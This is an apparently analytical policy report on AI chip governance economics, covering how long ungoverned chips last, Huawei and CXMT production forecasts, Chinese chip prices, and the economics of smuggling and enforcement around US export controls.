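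Suppose both chips in the earlier example last eight years and prices stay constant. The day-one R is still $15,000, because the ungoverned chip the attacker could buy instead also lasts longer. But at the end of year five, R is now about $5,600 instead of zero. If the alternative is rented compute at a fixed $8,000 a year, the longer life raises the day-one R from $15,000 to $39,000.

A chip's later years tend to be worth less. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 earns half of its six-year cash in the first two years, while doing only a third of its work.

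### Better chips, and what happens when nobody can get them

Owners usually retire working chips because something better is available. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI grew 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Release prices doubled only about every five years, so performance per dollar rose 40.8% a year.

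At those rates, a new chip does about 11 times as much arithmetic per second as one released five years earlier. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, grew only 22.6% a year, so the new chip is 2.8 times as fast on work limited by bandwidth. Generating text with a finished model is often limited this way. Old chips therefore fall behind much faster in training models than in running them.

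Limited power strengthens the case for replacing old chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that arithmetic per watt among each year's best chips grew 55.4% a year, or ninefold in five years. In a data centre with no spare power, new chips could therefore do nine times as much work as five-year-old ones using the same power. The owner may well scrap hardware that still earns several times its running cost.

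That reasoning assumes the owner can buy the new chip. In a shortage, rents for old chips rise further above running costs, and owners can't get new chips to replace them. Both economic reasons for retiring a chip weaken, so owners keep chips in service until they break. In September 2026, according to 정, an H100 rented for about 70% as much as its successor, the H200, and half as much as a B200. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed a contract in August that keeps A100s in service until 2029, nine years after their launch.

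Export controls can keep chips scarce for restricted buyers after the general shortage ends. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the controls created a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, and that recently proposed changes could narrow it to 3.54-fold. While the gap is wide, a restricted buyer's old H100s are among its best hardware, and retiring them would be foolish. If the glut that The Information described in late November lasts, it would encourage owners elsewhere to get rid of old chips, some of which could reach restricted buyers second-hand.

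### How many ungoverned chips are already in China?

The available data allow only a rough estimate of how many AI chips Nvidia has shipped to China. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of data from the market researcher IDC, reports 678,000 in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. If shipments in the half-year between were midway, the eighteen-month total is 2.8 million. Adding the chips reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* would bring it to 3.8 million, if the year in that headline was before 2025. The two half-years in the IDC data alone total 1.9 million.

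Three million is a reasonable round figure for lawfully sold Nvidia chips. Tavenner's estimate of smuggled chips would add about 15%. China also received 1.3 million AI chips from other suppliers in the first half of 2026, most of them Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, suggests that these chips can't yet fully replace Nvidia's for the most demanding work.

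Counting chips also overstates the computing power, since many of the Nvidia chips complied with export limits on performance. If the average chip had a quarter of an H100's performance, three million would equal 750,000 H100s.

Almost all of these chips are being used by their owners. An attacker would have to outbid those owners, paying what the chips could earn today regardless of their original price. A government could requisition them, but would lose the work they were doing. Petrie's adversary, who wants 10,000 to 100,000 chips, needs 0.3% to 3% of the stock and could probably buy or rent that many without raising prices much. A national effort to match the largest American developers, however, could not get enough chips this way at any price.

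### How fast the stock runs down

Suppose sales of ungoverned chips to China stop and the existing stock shrinks by 5% a year. Of three million chips, about 2.6 million (86%) would remain after three years and 2.3 million (77%) after five. At an annual loss rate of 1%, 95% would remain after five years. Even if every chip or memory fault in the Llama 3 training run had killed a chip, the resulting annual loss rate of 9% would leave 62% after five years.

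The stock shrinks far faster relative to demand. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table assumes that the stock can initially meet all of a buyer's demand and loses 5% of its chips a year.

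| Yearly growth in the buyer's demand | Share met after 3 years | Share met after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 77% |
| 1.5-fold | 25% | 10% |
| 2.5-fold | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 3.3-fold | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Demand in China may well grow more slowly than world demand, if only because controls limit what buyers there can install. But in every row except the first, the result depends much more on growth than on breakage. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, cutting the loss rate from 5% to 1% raises the five-year share only from 0.8% to 1.0%.

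Whether old ungoverned chips are a lasting alternative therefore depends on the attacker's goal. A project that needs a fixed amount of compute, such as running a particular model for an intelligence agency, could use the existing stock for longer than most governed chips will be in service. For a company trying to keep up with the frontier, that stock is nearly irrelevant within three years.

### Spare parts and repair

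Many of the faults that stop a server occur outside its AI chips. In data from Salpekar and colleagues, 18% of interruptions came from devices attached to the server's internal connections, 5.3% from network switches and cables, and 4.4% from storage drives. Technicians can replace most of these parts. A fault in HBM is harder to fix because the memory shares a package with the processor.

Operators can also salvage parts from dead machines. If one chip has failed in each of eight eight-chip servers, none of them can do a job that needs all eight chips. Moving the 56 good chips into seven of the servers makes seven complete machines and leaves the eighth for spare parts. If repair and salvage return half of the chips that would otherwise be lost, the yearly loss falls from 5% to 2.5%, and 88% of the stock survives five years instead of 77%. But holding spares ties up capacity. Cui and colleagues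 calculate that an operator who wants 99.9% availability for a job needs about 5% more hardware than the job uses.

A restricted buyer may not be able to get vendor repairs, which could speed up the decline considerably. At the lower IBM figure, a loss of 2% a month, 48% of the stock would remain after three years and 30% after five if nobody could repair anything. This is pessimistic, because an owner with plenty of scrapped servers could make many repairs without the manufacturer. Software support also ends. CUDA, Nvidia's main programming platform, dropped the V100's generation in August 2025. Owners can stay on old versions, but running new models on them takes more and more work.

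### When new chips are governed and old ones are not

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip is governed. Little changes at first, because plenty of older ungoverned chips keep the alternative cost, a(t), low. Over time some of them break, leaving fewer to buy, but the larger change is that each one does a smaller fraction of a new chip's work.

Running costs alone show the effect. At Zeoli's $0.40 an hour, an H100 in constant use costs about $3,500 a year to run. A governed chip entering service in 2028, the fast case in the earlier timeline, would arrive six years after the H100 and, on the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, do about 18 times as much arithmetic. Matching it would take 18 H100s, which would cost $64,000 a year to run, excluding the price of the chips. For work limited by memory bandwidth, it would take between three and four H100s, costing about $12,000 a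 year. Old chips would thus keep R low for an attacker who wants to run models, but would do much less to limit it for one who wants to train them. Once old chips become too expensive or too few, the next-cheapest route, such as domestic or smuggled chips, determines a(t).

The mandate would also raise a(t) and lower g(t), because buyers who dislike the restrictions would pay more for old chips and less for governed ones. Both changes increase R.

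Advance notice would instead postpone the rise in R. If Nvidia kept shipping to China at the rate of early 2026, two years' warning would let buyers add another 2.7 million ungoverned chips, nearly doubling the stock. The larger stock would age just as quickly, however. A governed chip sold on the first day of the mandate would compete with abundant and fairly recent ungoverned hardware when new, and with a smaller and much slower stock by the middle of its life.

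## How will China's own chipmaking change the cost of the alternative?

As older ungoverned chips fall behind, a buyer in China can turn to new ones made there. Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. If Ascends become cheap and plentiful while a governed chip is in service, the alternative cost, a(t), falls and the governed chip needs less protection. If they stay scarce, they do little to limit what an attacker would pay to unlock a foreign chip.

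### What limits the number of chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of HBM in a single package. Whichever component is scarcest limits the number of finished chips.

SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, makes the logic chips, but US and allied export controls keep it from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into each square millimetre through 2030.

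SMIC's dies may be worse, but it can make many of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that a foundry cuts into dies) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Ascends, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC is aiming higher, for 100,000 wafers a month within about two years and half a million by 2030. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes eight months to make, from starting the wafer to packaging the chip, so a decision to make more takes most of a year to reach buyers.

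Yield, the share of dies that work, depends heavily on die size. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70%, while an 800 mm² die with the same density of defects yields 12%. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies of about 665 mm² each, and its 2026 successor, the 950, uses two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the larger die would yield about 18% and the smaller about 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so the change would more than triple the number of good dies per wafer. However, the 950 has less total processing performance than the 910C, as McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a projection for the Council on Foreign Relations.

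Memory is the tightest limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is about to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E output is usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. Stacking explains much of the difficulty. If one bad layer ruins an eight-layer stack, raising the share of good layers from about 84% to about 96% raises the yield from 25% to 70%.

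Packaging is a relative strength for China, whose assembly firms have decades of experience, and Huawei is relying on it heavily. The company plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20%. Most of the gain has to come from using bigger dies or putting more of them in each package, so each failed package will waste more good silicon and memory.

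Software determines how much work a finished chip does. If poor software cuts a chip's useful output by 30%, each useful chip-year costs 43% more. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not complete a training run on Ascends even with Huawei's engineers on site. By April 2026, DeepSeek had released V4, a model optimised to run on Ascends. Better software also improves chips already in data centres, so it could lower a(t) much faster than a new factory could.

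### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI assumed that memory would limit Huawei's chip output through 2028, so it estimated that output from the memory supply. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much, all for Huawei. Other Chinese chip designers compete for CXMT's memory, so Huawei's share of it falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

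The model then allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, before most of the 2026 expansion. This lag, together with treating SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates, cuts the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100-equivalent.

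| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% of 23 million |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% of nearly 100 million |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese expansion | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

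Huawei's share in 2026 reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output would stay more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028. The smuggling row is a thought experiment with over $40 billion of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI calls implausible. The 2030 row is a rough calculation that assumes Chinese memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month of all kinds and give 30% of them to HBM. The 2 million figure is well above an analysts' estimate of 1.4 million.

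Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for running finished models. If it uses only Chinese HBM, its output on that measure rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

The forecast gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei comes mostly from memory in 2026, but by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips matters almost as much. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei and does 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028, the memory advantage shrinks to 11-fold while the advantage per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, for a gap of about 100-fold.

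Epoch AI's results depend on inputs that nobody outside the companies can check. It takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Epoch AI's estimate that 240,000 Ascends would use Chinese HBM in 2026 also looks high now. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

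Counting only Huawei's chips also understates Chinese supply. The IDC shipment data cited earlier include 1.3 million AI chips from suppliers other than Nvidia, most of them Chinese, in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in all of 2026.

Epoch AI's forecast doesn't cover the full five-year service life of the first governed chips. In the fast case set out earlier, these chips enter service in mid-2028, and the forecast covers only half of their service life. In the slow case, they enter service in 2031, after the forecast ends. The later years may matter because, in the optimistic scenario, Chinese output would grow from just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. That is growth of about 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year, faster than world demand for compute has been growing, so domestic chips could start to become cheaper just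 as the first governed chips reached buyers.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. For example, the Ascend 970 was originally due in late 2028, with peak performance similar to that of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei hopes to narrow the gap by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already does this in phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to release its own stacked chip, which will use a much denser process than Huawei's.

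In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next chip, the 960DT, which should now be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original date, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The Straits Times (2026) adds, in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, that each generation will double the computing power of the one before.

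An early 960DT would narrow the performance gap that Epoch AI predicted between Nvidia and Huawei, but it would have less effect on Huawei's lag in years. Epoch AI predicted that Nvidia's best chip would have 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's by 2027, because it expected the 950 to remain Huawei's best for nearly all of that year. A chip twice as fast as the 950 would halve that ratio to about 9. If Huawei also brought the 970 forward by three quarters, it would match the B200 with a lag of a little over three years, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

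The new schedule is not evidence that Huawei will have more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a 960DT has twice the computing power of a 950DT but needs twice as much HBM, Huawei can build only half as many from the same supply, so launching it earlier would not increase total computing power.

### The stockpiles, and a possible dip in 2027

Much of Huawei's recent output has used foreign parts. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung delivered 11.4 million stacks to China in total, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the stockpile to 13 million. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910Cs.

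Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks it lasted longer and models it as fully spent by the end of 2026. If Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, it had about 166 million gigabytes. Its late-2024 and 2025 production used around 122 million, allowing for the fifth of packages that fail. The remaining memory, roughly 45 million gigabytes, would make 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. HBM smuggled in 2025 would raise that to 430,000. Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

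Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected these dies to run out by mid-2026, but were less worried about that because they expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then.

The 910Cs account for roughly 340,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, and their production will stop when the stockpile runs out. Another 750,000 chips, adding about 380,000 H100-equivalents, are 950PRs, a version of the 950 with cheaper, slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. If Huawei made as many 950PRs in 2027 and got no foreign memory, it would need about 500,000 H100-equivalents from chips with Chinese HBM to keep its total output from falling. That is four times the 2026 estimate for those chips.

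On Epoch AI's assumptions, it might just manage this. About three and a half times as many HBM wafers go into chips finished in 2027 as in 2026, and a modest rise in yield could make up the rest. But CXMT's slow start makes a dip in supply more likely than those assumptions imply. Without the 950PR or smuggled memory, a dip would be almost certain, since even the 2028 figure for Chinese HBM alone is barely above the 2026 total. Demand is unlikely to stay flat over those two years, even if supply does.

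### How forecasts made in 2025 turned out

The best available benchmark for these forecasts is Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output, which is itself an estimate. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship.

| Forecast of chips made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 | – | – |
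| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

The Commerce Department figure that McGuire quotes was a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. McGuire's median case for 2025 was half that estimate, and his deliberately aggressive case roughly matched it. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. However, the September SemiAnalysis report by Patel and colleagues gave 805,000 for 2025, and gave a figure close to the lower forecast only for 2026.

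Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was low by a factor of at least five because they underestimated how far Huawei could work around the shortage of Chinese HBM. They predicted quite well how many chips Huawei could make with that memory. Epoch AI's figure is 240,000, close to their range, although each of these chips carries less memory than they assumed. But Huawei's foreign memory lasted longer than they expected, and Huawei designed half of its 2026 output around slower memory, which they had considered unsuitable for leading models.

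Forecasts of CXMT's progress have been right about dates but too high on quantities. Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* reported a SemiAnalysis prediction in September 2025. CXMT will probably produce some HBM3E before the end of 2026, but only in small quantities, and a source told Reuters that in tests it performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* had already reported that HBM3 was delayed to the second half of the year.

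McGuire's projections of computing power were more accurate than his projections of chip numbers. For 2026, he expected Huawei to produce under 3% of Nvidia's total computing power in the median case and 4% in the aggressive one. Epoch AI's estimate is just under 4%. The extra chips Huawei made were mostly weak, so an error of half a million chips changed the share by only about a percentage point. For 2027, he projects 1% in the median case and 2% in the aggressive one.

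### How production gets cheaper with practice

Manufacturers usually find that costs fall as they gain experience. The standard learning curve assumes that each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, cuts the cost of a unit by the same share, L:

C(n) = C(1) · n^(−b), where 2^(−b) = 1 − L

C(n) is the cost of the nth unit. If L is 20% and the 100,000th chip costs $10,000, the 200,000th costs $8,000, the 400,000th costs $6,400 and the 800,000th costs $5,120. The savings slow down because each doubling takes more chips than the last.

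On the wafer figures in Epoch AI's model, CXMT would have started about 210,000 HBM wafers by the end of 2026, 720,000 by the end of 2027 and 1.65 million by the end of 2028, ignoring the few it started before 2026. That is nearly three doublings in two years. If each doubling cut costs by the same 20%, a stack would cost a third less at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, and almost half less by the end of 2028. The 20% is only an illustration, and CXMT's true rate for HBM could be quite different.

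CXMT's record with ordinary memory suggests that it can improve its HBM yields. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #17 nm* cites a Citigroup analysis that CXMT's yields of DDR5, the memory in ordinary computers and servers, rose from 50% to about 80%. That alone would cut the cost of each good chip by 37.5%. For HBM, raising yields from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would cut the cost by 64%. At a 20% learning rate, a reduction that large would take between four and five doublings of cumulative production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* predicts slower learning for HBM than for ordinary memory, because stacking and bonding are new to CXMT and a stack can warp. Each new generation of HBM also makes some of the experience obsolete.

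### Why buyers may not see the savings

The learning curve describes the manufacturer's cost, but an attacker pays the market price. During a shortage, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose buyers have $10 billion to spend and Huawei can make 250,000 chips. They will bid the price up to $40,000. A year later, they have $15 billion and Huawei makes 300,000 chips, so the price rises to $50,000. Even if each chip now costs half as much to make, Huawei keeps the saving. The price falls only when the number of chips grows faster than the amount buyers have to spend.

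Chinese AI chip prices have risen in 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the September price of Huawei's 950DT, the version of the 950 with fast memory, above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20% to 50% more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier. The Straits Times gives the increase as 60%. Epoch AI's assumption of $20,000 was reasonable when it had no published price to use, but it is now badly out of date. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* reports smaller rises for chips already on sale, from about 60,000 to over 80,000 yuan for the 950PR since the start of the year, and from about 90,000 to over 110,000 for the 910C.

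Rising costs explain some of this. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) finds that memory costs five to seven times as much as in early 2025, and Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels. But the two versions of the 950 use the same logic dies, and the one with fast memory costs about three times as much, which suggests how much a scarce part can add to a chip's price.

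The required resistance, R, varies a lot across this range of prices. In the table, a governed chip with an H100's performance sells for $25,000, as in the earlier example, and all the chips last equally long. The 950s each count as half an H100. The 910C counts as 60% of one, which McGuire says is what DeepSeek's researchers found in use.

| Ascend | Price of one | Cost of matching an H100 | R on day one |
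|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slow memory | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$1,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled foreign HBM | $16,400 | $27,000 | $2,000 |
| 950DT, new HBM | $37,000 | $74,000 | $49,000 |

The figures are rough, particularly for the 950DT, which was due at the end of the year and had only a quoted price. Newer number formats also make the 950DT better value for some work than the table implies. Even so, an attacker whose work suits the 950PR has no reason to break a governed chip. An attacker who needs fast memory can, for now, buy 910Cs at nearly the same cost. That option ends once the foreign HBM is gone, and R then rises from about $2,000 to $49,000. This would have the same effect as a government closing a route, and it could happen before any governed chip is on sale. R would then fall back by 2028 only if Chinese HBM became much cheaper.

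All three prices assume that the attacker can find a seller. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker, has doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year and, according to 观察者网, is diverting some chips that it had meant to use itself. If Huawei holds its prices down and rations its chips, a(t) is higher than the list price for a buyer it turns away. A buyer with state backing may be served first. The American memory maker Micron expects tight supply to last beyond 2027.

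### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that US controls have "already largely backfired" by handing the Chinese market to domestic firms. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huang says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, though IDC recorded 678,000 of its chips going to China in the first half of 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose after the controls began, from practically nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. Epoch AI says the controls also help Huawei improve its software, because they push more work onto its Ascend chips, which exposes faults that its engineers can fix.

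The opposing case rests on the equipment and memory that China has been unable to buy. McGuire attributes the weakness of Huawei's chips to SMIC's lack of advanced equipment, and Epoch AI concludes that export controls have made progress much harder, slower and more expensive. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM during trade talks in 2025, which supports this view. They estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with the 300,000 they forecast.

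That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on the assumption that Huawei can use all of SMIC's advanced capacity and sell every chip, but it removes only the controls on memory. If Chinese firms could also buy Nvidia's best chips freely, many would, and Huawei would have fewer customers and less reason to expand.

Huang's argument has a similar weakness, because growth since 2022 does not show what would have happened without controls. Patel and colleagues note that China was seeking self-sufficiency in chips before the controls. Ma's article says that US restrictions have added urgency, but an economist in it credits the industry's progress to long-term research, investment and state support. Those making these arguments also have interests in the outcome. Huang wants to sell chips in China, McGuire's paper argues for keeping the controls, and SemiAnalysis has campaigned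 for stricter ones.

Separating controls on finished chips from controls on equipment and memory resolves much of the disagreement. Keeping out Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers and revenue, while keeping out lithography machines and HBM limits what it can make for them. China has faced both kinds of control since 2022, with those on HBM added at the end of 2024, so it is quite possible that investment is higher and output lower than they would have been without the controls.

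For the owner of a governed chip, both kinds of control raise a(t) at first by raising the price of Ascends, because one increases demand for them and the other restricts their supply. The investment that the controls prompt lowers a(t) later, if the new factories and tools work. Washington can shift that timing by changing one kind of control without the other. Allowing more Nvidia chips, such as the H200, into China would relieve the shortage immediately and weaken Huawei's reason to invest. Relaxing the controls on HBM would let Huawei use SMIC's spare capacity, and Ascends could become much cheaper within a year or two.

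## What does tighter or looser enforcement do to smuggled and rented compute?

Buyers in China who cannot get enough Ascend chips can still use Nvidia chips that US rules bar them from buying, either smuggled into the country or rented from data centres abroad. An arrest or a new regulation can change the price of smuggled or rented chips within weeks, while a new factory takes years to change the price of domestic ones.

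### What a smuggled chip costs

A smuggler buys the chip outside China, often through a front company, pays to move it, loses some shipments to the authorities and risks punishment. The price of a chip that arrives is then

p = (1 + m) × (B + H + qD) / (1 − q)

B is the purchase price, and H is the handling cost, including freight, false paperwork and brokers. The authorities seize a share q of the chips, D is the penalty the smuggler expects for each seized chip, and m is the middlemen's margin. Dividing by 1 − q spreads the cost of the seized chips over the ones that get through.

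In an invented example, a smuggler pays $30,000 for each chip and $3,000 for handling, with no penalty or margin. If the authorities seize 10% of the chips, each delivered chip costs $36,667. If they seize 40%, it costs $55,000. The cost rises faster at higher seizure rates. Going from 10% to 20% adds about $4,600, and going from 40% to 50% adds $11,000. With a penalty of $10,000 per seized chip and a 20% margin, the price of a delivered chip is $45,333 at a 10% seizure rate and $74,000 at 40%.

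Seizures may be the smallest part of enforcement in practice. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) observe in *5G CATS* that in recent US cases, investigators reconstructed the trade from shipping and payment records months or years later, after the chips were gone. Catching a regular smuggler exposes that smuggler's earlier shipments, so the authorities can detect a large share of the trade while intercepting very little of it.

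The penalty also falls unevenly. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the legal risk falls on people elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what later resellers do unless they know that a reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask, however, if they see warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable, but prosecuting them usually requires arrest and extradition.

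The formula gives the price at which smugglers are willing to supply chips. If a crackdown drives half of them out of business, the rest can charge whatever buyers will pay, and m can grow far beyond any ordinary trading margin.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Large-scale smuggling is fairly recent. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen found no public evidence of it before October 2023, when Washington tightened its first chip controls. By early 2024, industry sources were telling him about large H100 smuggling operations.

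Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 with a 90% interval of 211,000 to 1.1 million. The yearly medians are about 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, and they don't sum exactly to the median for both years. The smuggled chips' computing power totals 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. This number is higher than the chip count because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

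Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divided the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators detect.

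Nobody knows what share of smuggled compute the known cases represent. Epoch AI's median estimate, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. Before any discount, 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if the share is 80% and 2.8 million if it is 10%.

For its second method, Epoch AI assumed that China had between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the method based on allegations. The two results are close, but the ranges are so wide that the methods were very unlikely to contradict each other.

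Two other estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips (range 20,000 to 800,000), and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Neither offers much independent support, because Epoch AI based its count of sellers partly on the CNAS model and ChinaTalk extrapolated from the CNAS figure. Some of the underlying data are also weak. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the sellers' numbers were probably unreliable.

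Customs records are a separate source of evidence, and they make the lowest smuggling estimates hard to believe. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 100,000 chips, or a fifth of Epoch AI's total, through Malaysia alone.

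### Did prosecutions move prices?

The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 vary widely in size. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China over almost three years through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The 2026 Super Micro indictment alleges that employees steered $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the chips reached China. Rajaraman and colleagues report that on 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers.

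Black-market prices before and after the Super Micro case are the best evidence of what enforcement does.

| Period | Price in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, one broker's sales | $230 million for $180 million of hardware | 1.3 |
| 2024–25, another broker's sales | $103 million for $50 million of hardware | 2.1 |
| Late 2025, B300 server | About 4 million yuan | 1.0 |
| April 2026, B300 server | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 |
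| Around mid-2026, B300 server | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0–2.8 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's case list. The other rows are about a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips. The Next Web (2026) puts the server's US list price at about $550,000, while TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* puts it closer to $400,000, so the last row gives a range.

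The Los Angeles charges had no visible effect, since B300 servers were selling for about their US list price a few months later. Supply had been plentiful in mid-2025, when a distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* said, "There's no shortage." Nobody appears to have published prices from before and after the October 2026 arrest.

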